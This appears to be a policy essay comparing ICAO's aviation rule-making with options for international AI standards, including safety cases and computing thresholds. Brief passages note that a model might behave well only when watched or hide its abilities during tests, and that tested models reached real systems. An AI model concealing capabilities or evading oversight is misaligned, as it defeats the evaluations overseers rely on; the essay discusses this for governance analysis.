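In aircraft design, ICAO deliberately leaves the detailed rules to national regulators. In the early 1950s it tried to create its own category of certified aircraft, but states could not agree on the performance standards, and the Council gave up the idea in 1956. Since then, the annexes have set broad requirements, and each state has had to write its own detailed code or choose another state's. ICAO also published examples of acceptable methods, most of them developed in 1957, but nobody updated them for newer aircraft, and ICAO dropped them in 1972.

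This arrangement saves a great deal of work. Few countries could check every system on a new airliner themselves. Under the Chicago Convention, states are expected to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and the EU have gone further, agreeing that their standards are "sufficiently compatible to permit reciprocal acceptance of approvals".

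The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other regulators largely relied on its work. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused automatic flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and EASA did so on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next day. ICAO had no power to ground it, so each state had to decide for itself.

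The FAA grounded the MAX only two days after China did, and no MAX crashed in that time. Most of the harm from dependence had come earlier, when one regulator missed a flaw that then entered fleets around the world. The crashes also made other regulators less willing to defer to the FAA. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but EASA carried out its own review and waited until January 2021.

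Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose 40 governments accepted an American finding that a new model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. If the testers had missed a way around the model's safeguards, all 40 would be exposed to the same danger. To catch the mistake, at least one other government would need the skill and the access to the model to repeat the test, and the willingness to disagree with the United States in public.

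### What a lead regulator needs

The FAA's success with collision avoidance depended first on its expertise. It had spent years testing prototypes, so other countries could adopt a system that worked, and many based their own approvals on its published guidance. If the FAA had only demanded safer aircraft, they would have had no system or guidance to adopt.

The United States also controlled access to a market others wanted. Foreign airlines could have avoided the American rule by giving up their flights there, but few would have considered it. The same rule from a small country with equally good engineers might not have changed the equipment that aircraft carried in Asia.

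Finally, a lead regulator must be *willing to refuse entry*, even to companies from friendly countries. The EU had the expertise and the market to regulate airline emissions, but it backed down when other large economies resisted together. The United States has been firmer on security. It requires foreign airlines to send passenger data before a flight, and Microsoft's chapter notes that the US may turn away airlines that refuse, regardless of the Convention's provisions on access.

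No government clearly has all of these qualities for frontier AI. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Expertise | Market others want | Willingness to refuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very strong | Strong | Weak in law, uncertain in practice |
| European Union | Moderate | Strong | Strong in law, uncertain in practice |
| China | Strong | Mixed | Strong at home, mainly over political content |

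### The United States

OpenAI's proposal for US leadership is plausible on technical grounds because the United States has the leading AI companies and CAISI has experience testing their models. CAISI can learn about a new model early, much as the FAA learned from prototypes in its own aircraft.

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and President Trump opposed constraints on its development. In July, Völkerrechtsblog described American policy as a patchwork of rules for particular industries, voluntary commitments and state laws. California has its own law for frontier developers, and several of the largest are based there. Other governments could copy that law, but California cannot negotiate international standards on behalf of the United States.

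The Trump administration seems to control some releases through the de facto licensing system that Conner described, but the framework is unpublished, so other countries cannot copy it or check whether it works. The FAA's guidance on twin-engine flights was useful abroad because any regulator could read it and apply the same method.

The United States could quickly become a lead regulator for AI, since it already has the expertise and the market. A federal law requiring safety tests for every frontier model sold in the country, including foreign ones, would provide much of what it still lacks. But a future president could decline to enforce the law, and governments that had relied on American tests would then need their own.

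### The European Union

The EU is in nearly the opposite position. Its AI Act is binding, applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and includes duties for developers of general-purpose models. But most of the leading developers are based elsewhere, so European officials depend heavily on foreign companies for access to models and information about them.

Supporters of the EU's AI Act hoped it would be as influential as the EU's data protection law, which led many foreign companies and governments to change their own rules. Huang wrote in Völkerrechtsblog that this influence "has yet to materialize". The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 has probably limited its influence, because other countries have had little chance to see those duties working.

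Huang's verdict may be too harsh. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also places extra duties on systems with a large effect on people's lives or rights. That is only weak evidence of European influence, since two governments could reach the same idea separately. The evidence would be stronger if other countries began to accept compliance with the EU's technical standards as proof that a company had met their own rules.

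The EU backed down in the dispute over airline emissions, and it could face similar pressure over AI. The United States and China have little in common on AI policy, but both might object if the EU blocked their companies' best models. If the EU backed down again, foreign developers would have less reason to take its next deadline seriously.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has skilled developers and the strongest open-weight models. It has had rules for generative AI services since 2023, and has discussed a comprehensive AI law but not passed one. It has also founded an intergovernmental organisation for AI, which neither the United States nor the EU has done.

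Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, and China announced the organisation's creation the next day. It is based in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (People's Daily, 2026) named Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to poorer countries' calls for a larger role, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals.

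*People's Daily* is a Communist Party newspaper, and its report came from China's state news agency, so its praise for the project is not independent evidence. The membership list is more informative, since it has twenty-nine countries, which is enough to start an organisation but less than a sixth of ICAO's membership. The agreement's stated aims, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, are also too general for a developer to work out from them which tests to run.

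Open-weight models give China another kind of influence. If universities in Pakistan and Laos build their services on Chinese models, they may also adopt the testing methods that Chinese developers publish with them. But China gives up some control when a company releases such a model, because the government cannot take back a copy that a foreign university has downloaded. The FAA, by contrast, can bar an aircraft from American airports.

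Countries can sometimes agree on AI without a lead regulator. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) use a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, as their main example in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, and call it the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. The recommendation sets out principles, which governments can support without deciding what test score should stop a model's release. They can't make that decision until someone has done the technical work.

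### What happens with two rival leaders

Aviation has two lead regulators, the FAA and EASA. They disagreed over which aircraft the rules on long flights should cover, and ICAO chose the American approach without causing a split. But the United States and the EU are allies that accept many of each other's approvals, whereas the United States and China might each reject an AI test because the other had written it.

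Smaller countries would then have to choose one set of rules or accept both. Indonesia helped found the Chinese-led organisation, but its companies may still want American models. If the United States and China required different safety tests, Indonesia could accept a pass in either. This would put little burden on its companies, but developers could pick the easier test. Indonesia could instead require both tests, but some developers might then withhold their models because they did not think its market justified the extra testing. Many governments would probably follow whichever country supplied most of their AI.

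The Soviet Union's absence is the closest test in ICAO's history. According to Microsoft's chapter, 52 nations attended the Chicago conference in 1944. The Soviet Union stayed away and did not join ICAO until 1970. Until then, the United States and its allies developed international aviation rules without their main rival.

ICAO's history shows that a standards body can start and do useful work without one of the world's two strongest powers. It also shows that a rival may later join an organisation whose rules it did not write, and then influence new rules. The satellite navigation standards ICAO adopted in 2001 covered Russia's GLONASS as well as the American GPS.

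Nobody knows what ICAO would have done with the Soviet Union as a founding member, so the Soviet case does not show that leaving a rival out is harmless or that it speeds up the work. The circumstances also differed from those of AI. Soviet airlines carried most of their passengers within the Soviet Union and to friendly countries, so the Soviet and ICAO systems had limited contact, and other governments could refuse entry to a Soviet airliner. Chinese and American models already compete for the same users, and open-weight models can cross borders without a government's permission.

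The Soviet Union probably had more reason to join ICAO as its international flights increased. China may not have a similar reason to join an American-led AI body, since its developers can reach foreign users without joining and it now has an organisation of its own. Other countries also could not comfortably wait 26 years for China to join, as they did for the Soviet Union.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an air transport agreement in 1966, and direct flights between Moscow and New York began in 1968, two years before the Soviet Union joined ICAO. The United States and China could similarly start with a narrow agreement on AI, such as one on the incident notifications that Bessent and He discussed, while still disagreeing about who should write the global rules.

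## Which hazards get international rules quickly

ICAO can act much faster on a single hazard than on a whole technology. The ICAO Council adopted a standard on cockpit doors six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while its first standards on drones took almost five years. But even a rule that is adopted quickly may take years to apply. After a Malaysian airliner disappeared in 2014, ICAO took two years to adopt a rule on tracking aircraft in distress, and the rule did not apply for almost nine more years.

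The table counts each lag from the accident or attack that did most to prompt the rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Adoption | Application | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | 11 September 2001 | 15 March 2002 | 1 November 2003 | 2 years 2 months |
| Position reports every 15 minutes | 8 March 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 4 years 8 months |
| Position reports every minute in distress | 8 March 2014 | March 2016 | 1 January 2025 (originally 2021) | 10 years 10 months |
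| No lithium-ion battery cargo on passenger aircraft | 3 September 2010 | 22 February 2016 | 1 April 2016 | 5 years 7 months |

### Cockpit doors after September 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got into the cockpits of four airliners. ICAO's *U.S. Actions to Enhance Flightdeck Security* (2002), which the United States presented to South American regulators, describes the American response. A team of specialists made its recommendations on 1 October, and the FAA let airlines add simple locks and bolts without waiting for its approval. In January 2002, the FAA issued a permanent standard. By 9 April 2003, doors on American airliners had to withstand forced entry, small-arms fire and grenade fragments.

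ICAO followed two months later. Its list of amendments shows that the Council adopted that year's changes to the annex on aircraft operations on 15 March, although the American paper dates the decision to February, when ministers met to discuss aviation security. The door rule was a recommended practice from November 2002 and became compulsory on 1 November 2003, less than 26 months after the attacks. The hypothetical cockpit standard, by comparison, needed 32 months from proposal to application.

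Rules on cockpit doors required little new technical work. The FAA's standard reflected provisions on doors in ICAO's airworthiness annex, so ICAO seems to have had some of the technical requirements already. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* put the cost of buying and fitting a door at $12,000 to $17,000, which is very little for an aircraft worth tens of millions. Doors are also easy to inspect.

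American pressure probably helped. US officials raised the subject at at least 14 international meetings, and the FAA gave foreign airlines flying to the United States the same April 2003 deadline as American ones. Those foreign airlines should have had the new doors nearly seven months before ICAO's rule became compulsory, so the rule mattered most for airlines that did not fly to the United States.

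ICAO also kept the rule narrow. It did not require interim locks, according to Breaking Travel News' *United States Sets Deadline for Foreign Airlines*, and its standard covered only passenger aircraft that weighed more than 45.5 tonnes or had more than 60 seats. The FAA described its own rule, which originally covered cargo aircraft too, as more restrictive. In July 2003, however, the United States let cargo airlines adopt an approved security programme instead (Federal Register, 2003). In 2018, ICAO raised its weight limit to 54.5 tonnes after business aviation groups asked for a change, according to OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations staff.

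A reinforced cockpit door that keeps out hijackers can also keep out the crew. In 2002, the FAA stopped giving cabin crew keys to the cockpit and was still working out how they could discreetly warn the pilots of trouble. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit. The reinforced door stopped the captain from getting back in, and the co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

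### Aircraft tracking after flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. *Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS)* (Welton, 2024) cites both this disappearance and the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 as reasons for new rules. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage of flight 447.

ICAO divided the problem in two. Under *normal tracking*, an airline must obtain the position of each of its aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. Many long-haul aircraft could already report their positions by radio or satellite. The rule applied from November 2018 and, according to Aviation Today (2020), airlines around the world were following it by 2020.

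*Distress tracking* was harder. An aircraft in trouble must automatically transmit information that reveals its position at least once a minute. When the Council adopted this rule, Payload Asia reported that the changes would all take effect by 2021. But manufacturers first had to develop and certify new equipment, and ICAO changed the date twice:

- **March 2020.** ICAO postponed the rule to 2023. Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* quoted ICAO as saying that the industry was not ready, so states could not realistically enforce the original deadline. The airlines' trade association had found no state with its own distress-tracking regulations.
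- **July 2022.** ICAO revised the date again after the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the industry. ICAO's *ADS Guidance* explains that aircraft of more than 27 tonnes need the equipment by 1 January 2025 if they received their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024.

Some manufacturers could not certify their equipment in time even for the 2025 date. ICAO told its members that several states were therefore preparing exemptions, but it did not change the date. The Dominican Republic raised the remaining technical obstacles at the ICAO Assembly later that year, in a paper titled *Technical Limitations for the Implementation*.

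The rule also leaves out aircraft that entered service before 2024. If the aircraft that flew as MH370 were still in use, it would not need a distress tracker. Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, so many will probably still be flying without one in the 2040s.

ICAO adopted the two tracking rules within a few months of each other in response to the same accident, which makes them useful to compare. Airlines could follow the first largely with equipment they already had, but the second depended on equipment that manufacturers had not finished. This difference probably explains most of the six-year gap between the dates the rules began to apply.

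### The ban on lithium-ion battery cargo

A lithium-ion battery can overheat, catch fire and set off the batteries packed around it. On 3 September 2010, a UPS cargo aircraft carrying many lithium batteries caught fire and crashed near Dubai, killing both pilots. More than five years later, the ICAO Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. ICAO announced the ban on 22 February 2016 and brought it into force 39 days later, on 1 April (ICAO, 2016).

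An amendment to an annex could not have applied so soon, because Article 90 gives states at least three months to register disapproval. As ICAO explained to its members, the Council had instead amended the Technical Instructions, its detailed rules for carrying dangerous goods. The Council can change these without that wait.

Airlines could also comply without installing new equipment. They only had to refuse one type of freight, which staff could identify by its "Cargo Aircraft Only" label. National Law Review noted that the ban did not cover batteries packed with or contained in equipment, or those in passengers' own devices. Manufacturers could still ship laptops on passenger flights and loose batteries by cargo aircraft or sea.

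However, the 2010 crash had involved a cargo aircraft, and ICAO still allowed cargo aircraft to carry the batteries. It did tighten the rules for these shipments, including by limiting batteries shipped on their own to 30 percent of full charge. AIN's *ICAO Bans Lithium-ion Battery Shipments by Passenger Airlines* (2016) reported that the ban had failed to quiet the industry's concerns because it did not cover cargo aircraft.

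ICAO described the ban as temporary and expected to have a standard by 2018 for packaging that would make the batteries safer to carry. It missed that date, and the ban was still in its instructions for 2025 and 2026. From 1 January 2026, ICAO also applied the 30 percent limit to most lithium-ion batteries packed with equipment. Governments could agree to keep loose batteries off passenger flights without agreeing on how well a package must contain a fire to count as safe.

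### What the fast rules have in common

The rules on doors, normal tracking and batteries had several advantages. A well-known accident had made the danger hard to dispute. Each rule dealt with one physical problem: a weak door, a long gap between position reports or a battery that overheats. A remedy was already available at a modest cost, and officials could easily check whether an airline had adopted it. Distress tracking also had a well-known accident and a clear physical problem behind it, but the equipment wasn't ready, and the rule took the longest.

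ICAO also chose problems much narrower than the threats behind them. In 2002, for example, it wrote a standard for cockpit doors rather than one against terrorism in general.

All of these cases ended with ICAO adopting a rule, so they cannot show how often a hazard meets the same conditions and gets no rule, or gets one much later. The conditions probably make a fast rule more likely, but they don't guarantee one. The Air France crash in 2009 killed 228 people and exposed much the same problem as MH370, yet ICAO adopted no tracking standard until after MH370 disappeared. Collision-avoidance equipment also worked well for years before ICAO made it compulsory worldwide.

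### Cryptographic weaknesses

The table applies the same conditions to four AI hazards. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Hazard | Visible accident | One clear mechanism | Remedy available | Modest cost | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic weaknesses | No, but a specific discovery | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Autonomous hacking | Yes, though AI's role may be unclear | No | Partly | Mixed | No |
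| Help with biological weapons | No | No | Partly | Mixed | Partly |
| Loss of human control | No | No | No | Probably not | No |

The cryptographic weaknesses come closest to the aviation cases. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

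Replacement standards already existed because governments had been preparing for a different threat, future quantum computers that may be able to break much of today's cryptography. NIST published the replacements, which use different mathematics, in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

Governments had already begun to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

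The switch will cost far more than new cockpit doors. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods, and some of their equipment cannot be updated. Anyone can check a public website by connecting to it and seeing which methods it accepts, but a company's internal systems are much harder to check.

The replacements may eventually become insecure too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The company had found no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes it as being "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. A sensible international rule would therefore require organisations to be able to replace their cryptography again.

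The international response so far consists of advice. Britain's cybersecurity agency also called for a faster switch. Executive Gov describes recommendations from a G7 working group, including that organisations list the cryptography they use and plan its replacement. NIST is acting much like a lead regulator, since it wrote the standards that others are now adopting.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle backed the American guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). These companies supply much of the world's software and online services, so they can spread post-quantum cryptography without a treaty. An international body might be most useful in helping poorer countries replace equipment that software updates can't fix.

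### Autonomous hacking

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models had no help, and the testers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the institute acknowledged that the speed of progress had surprised it.

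The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Its results are good evidence of what the models can do, but they do not show that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

Criminals are already using other models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

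Familiar security weaknesses have established remedies, such as installing updates promptly, but there are a great many weaknesses, and millions of organisations have to fix them. A victim may also be unable to tell whether an AI system carried out an attack. A single international rule against autonomous hacking would probably either be too vague to enforce or cover only a small part of the problem.

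A standard might still be worth writing for a small part of this hazard. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems while developers or evaluators were testing their security skills. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A standard could require anyone running such a test to use a network with no route to the internet. An inspector could check the network, and the cost would be small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The rule wouldn't stop criminals, just as a cockpit door doesn't stop a bomb, but governments could probably agree on it quickly.

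### Biological weapons and loss of control

No publicly known biological attack has involved decisive help from AI. Regulators also have no single mechanism to target, because an attacker has to choose, obtain, grow and spread a pathogen, and a model might help with any of these steps. Developers can test for such help, but governments would have to agree on how much help is too much. Publishing the most realistic tests could give attackers useful information, but keeping them secret makes it harder for one country to check another's results.

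DNA sales may be a better subject for a fast rule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and many already do. A regulator could place test orders to see whether a company's checks work. Screening would offer some protection even if the customer had used an open-weight model, though not against someone who obtained a pathogen another way.

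Loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do, meets the fewest conditions. Researchers disagree about how it would happen and have no proven way to prevent it. Some proposed measures, such as slowing the development of frontier AI, could greatly disadvantage leading companies and countries. Testing is also difficult, because a model might behave well only while people are watching.

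Governments could still begin with a smaller problem, such as which automated research processes need immediate human review, a subject OpenAI's September proposal covers. They would first have to define what counts as a review, because a badly written rule could be satisfied by a person who approves hundreds of changes an hour without understanding them.

### Acting before the first accident

ICAO adopted its rules on doors, tracking and batteries after people had died. Aviation can recover from even a terrible accident, and regulators can use what they learn to protect later passengers. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before governments agreed on a response. If people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, governments might have no later chance to write a rule.

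The hazards that best meet the conditions for a fast rule tend to be those from which the world could most easily recover, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy ICAO's fast responses. For example, cryptographic weaknesses meet more of these conditions than loss of control does, but people can replace broken cryptography.

Supporters of international standards can reply that governments can act on near-misses and test results without waiting for a disaster. The cryptography announcement is good evidence for this, since the companies found the weaknesses through testing and reported no attack that used them. Anthropic and OpenAI said they ran such tests partly because defenders need time. Aviation offers a more limited precedent. ICAO banned battery cargo from passenger aircraft even though the best-known fires had been on cargo aircraft.

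But a warning is most useful when people know what to do about it. The US government could respond to the cryptographic weaknesses by telling organisations to adopt standards that NIST had already written. It has no equivalent remedy for loss of control over AI. Test results are also easier to dispute than a crash, particularly when testers have switched off a model's safeguards or used a simulated network. Other governments can act on a near-miss only if somebody reports it.

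Governments could avoid some of the argument by agreeing on a response before they see the result. Suppose ten countries' AI institutes decided in 2027 that a developer must tighten the security of its model's weights within 30 days if two of the institutes confirmed a particular test result. Governments would not have to negotiate the rule while the danger was growing. The developer could still dispute the result, and the arrangement would fail if a model hid its abilities during the test. Such concealment is a particular concern with loss of control, so governments would also need some safeguards that applied regardless of test results.

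## How a consensus body could write rules that last

If governments agree in advance how to respond to a dangerous test result, the wording has to fit models that nobody has built yet. ICAO has a similar problem with aviation technology, which changes more slowly. It can't reopen an annex whenever a manufacturer improves a radio, so it keeps much of the detail outside the annexes.

### Keeping detail out of the annexes

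One approach is the *performance-based standard*, which sets the result that an airline or state must achieve and leaves the method open. Aircraft used to need particular receivers to follow particular radio beacons. Under performance-based navigation, a route has an accuracy requirement instead. On a route labelled RNAV 1, an aircraft must stay within one nautical mile of its intended track for at least 95 percent of the flight. An airline can do this with satellite navigation or by measuring distances to ground beacons. If someone invents a better method, the requirement can stay the same.

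ICAO also moves detail into documents that it can change more easily. A manual explains how to meet each navigation requirement, and ICAO can revise it without a Council vote. GlobalSpec lists a version dated January 2023. ICAO's Technical Instructions on dangerous goods have more force than the manual, because Annex 18 requires states to make airlines comply with them. When the instructions change, as they did for the ban on lithium-ion battery cargo, the annex can stay as it is. Changing the instructions is still a political decision, because the Council has to approve it.

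ICAO relies on industry for many technical details. Its annex on aircraft operations requires airliners to carry flight recorders and refers to a specification called ED-112 for the crash conditions they must survive. ED-112 requires the recorder's memory to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. The specification comes from EUROCAE, a European membership body for companies and public authorities in aviation. RTCA is its American counterpart, and the two often write matching documents.

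These groups can produce far more detail than ICAO's panels of volunteers. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counted nearly 500 members, 5,000 experts and 50 working groups, which published 29 documents in a year.

| Document | Example | Who approves a change | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex standard | Duty to carry flight recorders | Council, by two-thirds, unless most states disapprove | Binds states that do not file a difference |
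| Technical Instructions | Ban on battery cargo | Council | Binds through Annex 18 |
| Manual | Performance-based navigation | ICAO's staff | Guidance |
| Industry specification | ED-112 | The industry body | None, unless an annex or regulator refers to it |

The industry groups want ICAO to rely on them more. EUROCAE's *Industry Standards in Support of ICAO Provisions to Enable Global Interoperability* made the case to the ICAO Assembly in 2022, and EUROCAE's *Industry Standards in Support of ICAO Provisions* made it again in 2024, citing the rapid pace of technology. At the 2025 Assembly, EUROCAE (2025) called for reviving a roundtable where ICAO and industry could avoid duplicating each other's work. The groups have an interest in the outcome, but their repeated requests suggest that coordination has been patchy.

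ICAO seems likely to prefer general rules if it ever regulates AI in aviation. According to ICAO's *Outcomes of 42nd Session of Assembly*, a committee at the 2025 meeting urged caution about being "overly prescriptive at this early stage". Some states thought even a regulatory framework would be premature.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works somewhat like an ICAO manual. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code describes how they can do it. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are complying with the Act, while those that refuse have to show compliance another way.

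Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. Drafting began in autumn 2024. The code was due in May 2025, but Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that it was late. Campaigners were also preparing a complaint alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest. The experts finished in July, after about ten months, less than half the time ICAO typically takes to draft and adopt a standard.

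OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Signing is voluntary, but the Act makes the underlying duties binding, and under its original timetable the Commission could fine companies for breaking them from 2 August 2026.

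The code is good evidence that a mixed group can write detailed guidance for frontier AI in under a year. It is weaker evidence about what an international body could do, because EU law already bound the companies and gave them a strong reason to sign. A voluntary code with no law behind it would probably attract fewer of the companies that most needed it.

### Appia and the proposed self-regulatory body

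The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 17 June, may be the closest thing AI has to EUROCAE. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic. Appia plans to write free, public specifications in two layers, one setting out requirements and the other explaining how to assess whether a model or product meets them.

Appia is meant to let companies reuse evidence. Suppose a bank buys software for assessing loan applications, and the software runs on another company's model. The model's developer would test the model against the relevant parts of the specification and pass its evidence to the software company, which would test only what it had added. The bank would then check how its own staff used the software. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, as long as the developer did not later change the model without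 telling the others.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a source of technical language that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work, but no regulator has to accept Appia's specifications. Nemko Digital, part of another founding member, says that whether compliance satisfies a legal duty depends on the jurisdiction. An ICAO for AI could give the specifications legal force by referring to them in a standard, much as ICAO does with ED-112.

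A second project would do more than write specifications. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He thought industry should provide most of its funding so that it could afford leading experts and enough computing power for large tests.

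Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA shows that an industry can pay for its own regulator, but it also has government backing that the AI companies cannot create for themselves. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules. If an AI body lacked similar backing, a developer that disliked a test result could leave it.

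Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he isn't neutral, but the worry is reasonable. Three companies could choose tests that cost $20 million to run, which would burden a smaller rival far more than them, and the rules would still look entirely technical.

### The Commission's plan for faster standards

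In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from outside the official standards bodies. The Commission could also issue its own *common specifications* as a fallback. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that a new expert centre would help set priorities. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

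Four years is too long for anything that depends on what the latest models can do. Even if the price of a given capability fell only fivefold a year, it would fall 625-fold over four years. But the average covers everything from batteries to building materials, and the plan's other measures may matter more for AI. Companies could use interim documents as evidence of compliance until the full standard was finished. Outside specifications could include ones like Appia's, if they met the Commission's conditions.

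### The same rule drafted three ways

What a rule specifies can matter as much as how quickly a body can adopt it. Suppose an international body wants to stop AI models from giving substantial help to people making biological weapons. In this invented example, Model A is the first model able to give such help, and its developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Two years later, another company uses better methods to train an equally capable Model B with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth as many.

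**A computing threshold.** The first draft requires outside experts to check the safeguards of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This rule is easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. The draft covers Model A but not Model B.

If the computation needed to match Model A kept falling at the same rate, developers could do it with fewer than 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months. If a standard were proposed on the day Model A came out and took as long as the cockpit standard, it would not apply until 17 months after that. A threshold of 10²⁴, which Trager and colleagues suggested, would last almost four years, but it would also cover many models that could not help anyone make a weapon.

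The second draft requires the same outside check for any model that scores above 50 percent on a named test of laboratory problem-solving. Models A and B both score 60 percent, so the draft covers both, regardless of what they cost to train.

This draft would also fail if, a few years later, most new models scored above 95 percent. The test could then no longer distinguish a model with a good student's knowledge from one that could guide a beginner through the whole process. Something similar has already happened in cybersecurity. The UK institute's hardest simulated network can still show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show which of the two OpenAI models that defeated it is more dangerous. The body would need a harder test and would have to argue again about the pass mark. It would also have to make sure that somebody tested cheap models from small developers, who might not realise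 what they had built.

**A safety case.** In the third draft, the developer must submit a safety case showing that releasing the model would not substantially help an attacker. An independent panel must accept it before release and review it every year. Model B's developer needs its own case, because its safeguards differ from Model A's. The panel may also have to reopen Model A's case if it relied partly on few attackers being able to afford a comparable model, since Model B has made that false.

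| Draft | Model A | Model B | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Covered | Not covered | The number |
| Score above 50 percent | Covered | Covered | The test, once most models do well on it |
| Safety case with yearly review | Covered | Covered, if the duty extends to its developer | The developer's argument, but not the rule |

The safety case requirement lasts longest, but the third draft doesn't specify who has to write one. Requiring one from every student who trains a small model would be absurd, so the body would need a way to pick out the models that matter, most obviously by computation or test scores. A yearly review could also come too late. If a developer released Model A's weights in January and the panel rejected its safety case in December, nobody could recall the copies.

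The drafts would therefore work better together, arranged like ICAO's documents. The duty to have an accepted safety case would go in the standard and could stay the same for years. The computing threshold and the test would go in something like the Technical Instructions, which the new body's council could change within weeks. Either the threshold or the test could trigger the duty on its own. The AI Act already has part of this design, since the Commission can adjust the threshold and designate a model below it.

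Governments would have to accept that a quick vote could extend their obligations. ICAO's members accept this for dangerous goods, where a mistaken ban costs some freight revenue. They might resist if a vote could delay their country's leading AI model.

### Finding a measure that people trust

Performance-based navigation works because everyone agrees on what a nautical mile is, so inspectors in different countries can compare an aircraft's track with its route and get the same answer. An AI standard that refers to "substantial help" with a weapon would be harder to apply consistently, because there is no agreed unit for measuring help.

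Test results for AI models also depend heavily on how people run the tests. OpenAI's list of what a frontier assessment should disclose includes the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Two institutes that chose differently on any of these could reach different conclusions about the same model. The national institutes are already working on shared methods, which would reduce the problem.

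European standards bodies have run into the same difficulty. The European Commission reviews their drafts against a checklist. Tests should be reproducible, wording should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company making it. A safety case would have trouble meeting these criteria because it depends on a panel's judgement and often on evidence about how the company works.

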